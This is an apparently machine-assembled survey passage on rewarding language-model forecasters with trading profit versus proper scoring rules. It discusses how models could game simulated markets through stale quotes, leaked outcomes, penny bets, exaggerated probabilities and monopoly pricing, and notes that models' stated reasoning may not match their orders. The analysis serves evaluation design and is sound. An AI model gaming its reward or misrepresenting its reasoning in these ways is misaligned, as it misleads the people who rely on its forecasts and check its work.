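| One bet at a fixed price | Pricing biases and out-of-date prices | Teaches only which side to take and how much to stake |
| Replayed order book | The same, plus arbitrage, speed and market making | Recorded traders don't react to the model |
| Live trading | The same, plus payments from the exchange | Slow and expensive |

The first environment is the closest to pure forecasting, but a model trained in it might still learn an easier way to profit. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) has models bet on English football at bookmakers' odds. The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the model's money. The researchers tested existing models on the 2023–24 season and set aside three earlier seasons for training. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%.

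The rules require at least one bet per matchday, so that a model can't just do nothing, but they allow bets of a penny. The test season starts with £220 and has 120 matchdays. A model that bet one penny per matchday would lose at most £1.20, or about 0.5%, which would beat every tested model's average without any forecasting skill. A model trained on this reward could easily learn this strategy before it learned to forecast.

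Live trading avoids some problems of simulation, but it produces evidence slowly. The 2,916 trades in Prediction Arena took eight weeks, and many of them were related bets on the weather. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training environment that rewards forecasts once the real outcomes are known. That makes contaminated data less likely, but training has to wait for the events to happen.

### False profits in a replay

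Training on a replay of past markets is much faster than training on live ones, because the outcomes are already known. But the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can exploit flaws in a simulator or its cost assumptions and produce strategies that fail badly in real markets. Such flaws matter more in training than in testing, because they change which strategies the model uses instead of only inflating the results of strategies that happen to benefit.

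Out-of-date prices are one such flaw. Suppose a contract last traded at 50 cents yesterday, and this morning's news raised the event's probability to 80%. If the replay still sells at 50 cents, a model that reads the news makes an average of 30 cents per contract, even though nobody was offering that price. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies on Polymarket, accepts a recorded order book only if it is recent, contains both bids and asks, and shows no bid above the lowest ask. It also records separately whether a market was suitable, whether an order could have traded, and whether it did.

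In a replay, a model can also buy contracts that were never on offer. In the basketball study, a typical arbitrage offered about 15 pairs and lasted 16 seconds. If the replay restores the original offers every second, a model can buy 240 pairs instead of 15. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a study of futures trading, acknowledges that its simulated trades add to the day's volume instead of replacing other people's trades. It considers this assumption mild when the program accounts for 4.5% of trading, but strained at 6.9%.

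Posted orders are also hard to simulate because they wait in line behind earlier orders at the same price. Polymarket publishes only the total size at each price, so Lejmi had to invent the individual orders and guess which ones traders had cancelled. If a guess moves the model forward in line, the model gets trades that someone else would have received.

Leaked outcomes are the most profitable flaw. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak that is easy to miss. Suppose researchers collect settled questions in June, and one asks whether something will happen by December. It must have settled early, which usually means that the event happened. A model trained on such data could learn to buy YES whenever the deadline is far away. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test set to questions that were originally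 due to close before they collected the data.

News searches can leak outcomes too, for instance when a website updates an old article. To guard against this in *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines dated after the forecast, and had a language model check what was left.

Even in a careful replay, a strategy can make money without any knowledge of the event. *PredictionMarketBench* compared a small language model with a simple program on four recorded Kalshi events. The program bought when a price fell well below its recent average and sold when the price rose well above it. It made $66.68 on $4,000, while the language model lost $110.62 and a program that traded at random lost $5.13. Nearly all the gain came from one Bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would do elsewhere. But a model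 rewarded for profit in this replay might learn a similar rule.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Most researchers who train forecasting models reward the forecast itself rather than the profit from betting on it. Turtel and colleagues used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. They showed it each question only once, because repetition let it memorise the answers. On 1,265 later questions, training improved the model's average Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, but Polymarket's prices did better, at 0.151.

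The researchers then simulated buying one contract per question, on whichever side was underpriced by the model's estimate. The trades cost $433 and made a profit of $52. If the questions were independent, that profit is about three standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be luck. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still know something the market has missed. But the untrained model and OpenAI's o1 also made money in the simulation, so the simulated prices may explain part of the profit. The simulation executed each trade at the last quoted price plus 1 cent, without checking that anyone was offering a contract at that price. The $52 profit is therefore weak evidence that the trained model would have made money on Polymarket.

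Later projects also trained the model to search for evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 settled Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. A model can research an event as if it were an earlier date, make a forecast, and then move to a later date. It cannot trade, so arbitrage and market making are impossible. *Forecast-Dojo* also excludes events with too little trading for the daily price to be reliable, and events whose price already implied a nearly certain result. All 12 models tested were less accurate than the market.

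Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, used this environment for reinforcement learning with the Brier score. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, and most of all for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. Afifi and colleagues trained a smaller model to search the web while hiding the market price from it. These are the results on later questions:

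| Study | Before training | After training | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| *AlphaBet* | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.498 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Not comparable | 0.254 | 0.189 |

The *AlphaBet* scores are higher because they add up the errors on every possible outcome, so only scores within a row are comparable. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, but both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Their training did improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happened.

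These studies measured forecasting, and only Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. The studies show that outcome rewards can improve a model's forecasts, but none of the trained models matched the market.

### Models trained on profit itself

The nearest experiment on a real prediction market is Lejmi's, which used market makers that were not language models. In the earlier work it built on, the trained market maker used its option not to trade between 61% and 98% of the time, partly because its reward penalised holding contracts. Lejmi's networks used that option on only 2% to 20% of steps. But when Lejmi removed the option from the older design in an early test, the network mostly posted prices so far from the market that nobody accepted them. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent rewarded with realised profit, which earned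 exactly zero for long stretches, apparently because it had set its prices to discourage trading.

Both agents learned to avoid losses by doing nothing, which required neither forecasting nor exploiting other traders. A model trained on profit may learn to do nothing before it learns arbitrage, especially if most of its early trades lose money.

Tran and Yu's models provide the closest evidence about language models. In one market, the model was given an asset's value and chose how much to buy. A model with 600 million parameters learned to order a quantity exactly equal to that value. In a market of the right size, this earned about 15% more than the competitive benchmark. In another market, where two sellers set prices, the same kind of model learned to charge its cost plus half a unit. When the researchers multiplied all the prices by ten, it still added half a unit, which was far too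 little.

In both cases, the model had learned a simple rule that suited the numbers in its training data. A model trained on 50-cent contracts might similarly learn to buy NO on every question about a celebrity. It would make money as long as the public overpaid for YES, and lose money when that changed.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained a language model to run a simulated business that buys perishable supplies. The reward was one if the model beat a reference profit and zero otherwise, which stops a single windfall from dominating. In the test, the trained model did $1,489 better per quarter than the untrained one, which lost $5,984 on average. The standard error of the improvement was $1,133, so it could easily be luck. On a prediction market, this kind of reward would also treat a 1-cent arbitrage the same as an excellent forecast,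 as long as both beat the reference.

### Paying for the probability

The obvious remedy is to reward the forecast with a proper scoring rule and leave trading out. A less drastic one is to keep profit but let software set the size of each bet. The exact rule matters. Suppose the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. These are the average rewards for reporting different probabilities, before fees:

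| Reported probability | Profit on one contract | Profit when contracts are proportional to the disagreement | Brier gain over the price | Growth in log wealth with Kelly bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.10 | $0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| 60% | $0.10 | $0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 80% | $0.10 | $0.06 | −0.0300 | −0.085 |
| 100% | $0.10 | $0.10 | −0.1500 | −∞ |

With one contract per question, the model learns which side to take but has no reason to report 60% rather than 100%. With proportional bets, it earns the most by exaggerating as much as possible. Only the last two rewards are highest for the honest answer. Log wealth has this property because Kelly bets turn the growth of the trader's money into a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. This equivalence does not hold if the model chooses its own stakes, as it does in KellyBench.

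The proportional rule comes from *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), by Gu, Kagan and colleagues, who ran the $200 Gemini trial. They prove that the rule makes money on average whenever the market is liquid enough and the forecast has a better expected Brier score than the price. The rule is therefore a good way to trade on a finished forecast, but using it as a training reward would teach the model to give a different forecast.

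Proper scores have problems too, because a model that can see the market price can easily score well by copying it. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved towards the price when shown it, and that none reliably beat it. Hiding the price forces the model to do its own research, but also removes useful evidence. Without the price, the leading models' Brier scores were 0.055 to 0.075 worse.

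Nechepurenko and Shuvalov evaluate agents by how much they improve on the market price at the same moment. Using this measure as the reward makes no difference to GRPO when every attempt covers the same question at the same time, because it subtracts the same market score from every attempt's reward, and GRPO already subtracts the group's average. If the model can choose when to answer, the measure does affect training, but the model can then also learn to wait for a stale price.

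The training method can distort a proper score as well. Ye, Zhang and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO changes the probability that the model learns to report. Suppose an event's true chance is 60%, and rewards vary twice as much between attempts when it happens as when it doesn't. Their formula for large groups then gives a training target of about 43%. In their experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme but hardly affected how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right. Turtel and colleagues also found this problem with standard GRPO, which put 39.3% of forecasts within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

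The choice of score also matters, though less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model with five proper scores. The version trained on the Brier score was best at telling which events would happen, and the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated.

Some researchers avoid using noisy outcomes as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) rewarded small models for matching Polymarket's price, which is less noisy than a yes-or-no result. But a model that matched the price perfectly would also reproduce its errors. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used another language model to grade the forecaster's work against a list of criteria. This gives feedback before the event happens, but it brings back a grader, and the model might learn to get high grades without forecasting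 better.

### Closing off the easy trades

A developer who wants to keep profit as the reward can instead restrict how the model trades. Allowing only one order per question rules out most market making and any arbitrage within that question. The model can still buy at stale quotes, buy YES contracts when NO is overpriced, or buy anything else that is cheap for reasons unrelated to its forecast.

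Profit from a single trade can also penalise a forecaster that is more accurate than the market. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes chances of 10%, 89% and 1%, and the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better average Brier score. If the forecaster can buy only the outcome on which it disagrees most with the market, it buys the first, paying 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average.

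Removing linked contracts would prevent complete-set arbitrage, but it would also remove many good questions. In Forecast-Dojo, 190 of the 230 test events have more than two outcomes. Some links would remain because they come from the meaning of the questions, such as the link between a semifinal and a final.

Separating the forecaster from the trader is more promising, as long as they are rewarded separately. A forecaster that receives a share of the trading profit is rewarded for reporting whatever makes the trading program bet well, which under proportional bets means exaggerating.

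Dividing profit between two learning agents can go wrong in another way. Lejmi rewarded one agent for the spread on each trade and made a second agent responsible for changes in the value of the contracts they held. The first agent traded too much because the second bore the losses. Together they lost an average of 72.3 price steps per market, compared with 46.1 for a standard single agent. When the first agent's reward also depended on how the price moved after each trade, the loss fell to 5.9.

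### The case for rewarding profit

Profit still has advantages that a score lacks. In live trading, it is hard to fake, because somebody else has to lose the money or the exchange has to pay it. (An owner with two accounts can still make one of them look brilliant.)

Profit also gives more weight to questions on which the model and the market disagree. A model can get an excellent average Brier score on a set of easy questions, but it can't earn much by trading on them if everyone else finds them easy too.

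The strongest argument for training on profit is that it rewards new information and can account for the cost of finding it. Afifi and colleagues estimate that researching one question cost about 24 cents with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1 cent with their own model. A 3-cent edge on five contracts is worth 15 cents, so research would pay for itself at 1 cent but not at 24. Training on a Brier score wouldn't teach a model to weigh the value of research against its cost unless the developer added a charge for searching.

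These advantages are largest in live markets, where training is slowest. Replaying past markets speeds up training but makes profits easy to fake. It therefore seems better to train a forecaster on a proper score and use live profit as an occasional test. The test has to stay occasional because a developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the one that earned the most has selected for profit, even if no model received it as a reward.

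### When a forecaster is rewarded for acting

Suppose a company wants a model that estimates the chance of a war or an epidemic, and trains it on trading profit because profit seems objective. If most of the profit came from trading against stale quotes, the model may be no better at estimating these chances than it was before training, but its trading record would still make people trust it.

Rewarding profit also gives the model reasons to do more than predict. A model scored on its probabilities can usually improve its reward only by changing them, whereas a trading model can also change which questions it trades, what orders it places and when, and might even gain by influencing prices or events. Developers then have many more kinds of behaviour to check.

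In Tran and Yu's experiments, such behaviour depended on who else was in the market. When they trained a model against a seller that copied the model's last price, it learned to charge the monopoly price, at customers' expense. When they trained it against copies of itself, it ended up near the competitive price. The models were small and the market was simulated, so this is not evidence that trading models would widen spreads on Kalshi. But a developer who tested a model only against copies of itself could miss the problem.

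The model's explanations may not reveal what it learned either. Tran and Yu also tested untrained language models, and most of those that wrote about starting a price war never started one. Someone checking a trading model should therefore look at its orders as well as its stated reasons.

To test whether a model's profit comes from forecasting, researchers can run the same model again with complete sets removed, prices refreshed just before each trade, and fixed rules for bet sizes. If most of the profit disappears, the model was probably not earning it by forecasting. If the profit remains, researchers can compare the model's probabilities with market prices corrected for known biases, since the model may simply have learned to buy NO.

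If a model is meant to predict, it is safer to give it no trading account and no share of the profits. Other software can trade on its forecasts within fixed limits. The model would then have no trading reward to put ahead of accurate forecasting, though this would not make its forecasts accurate.
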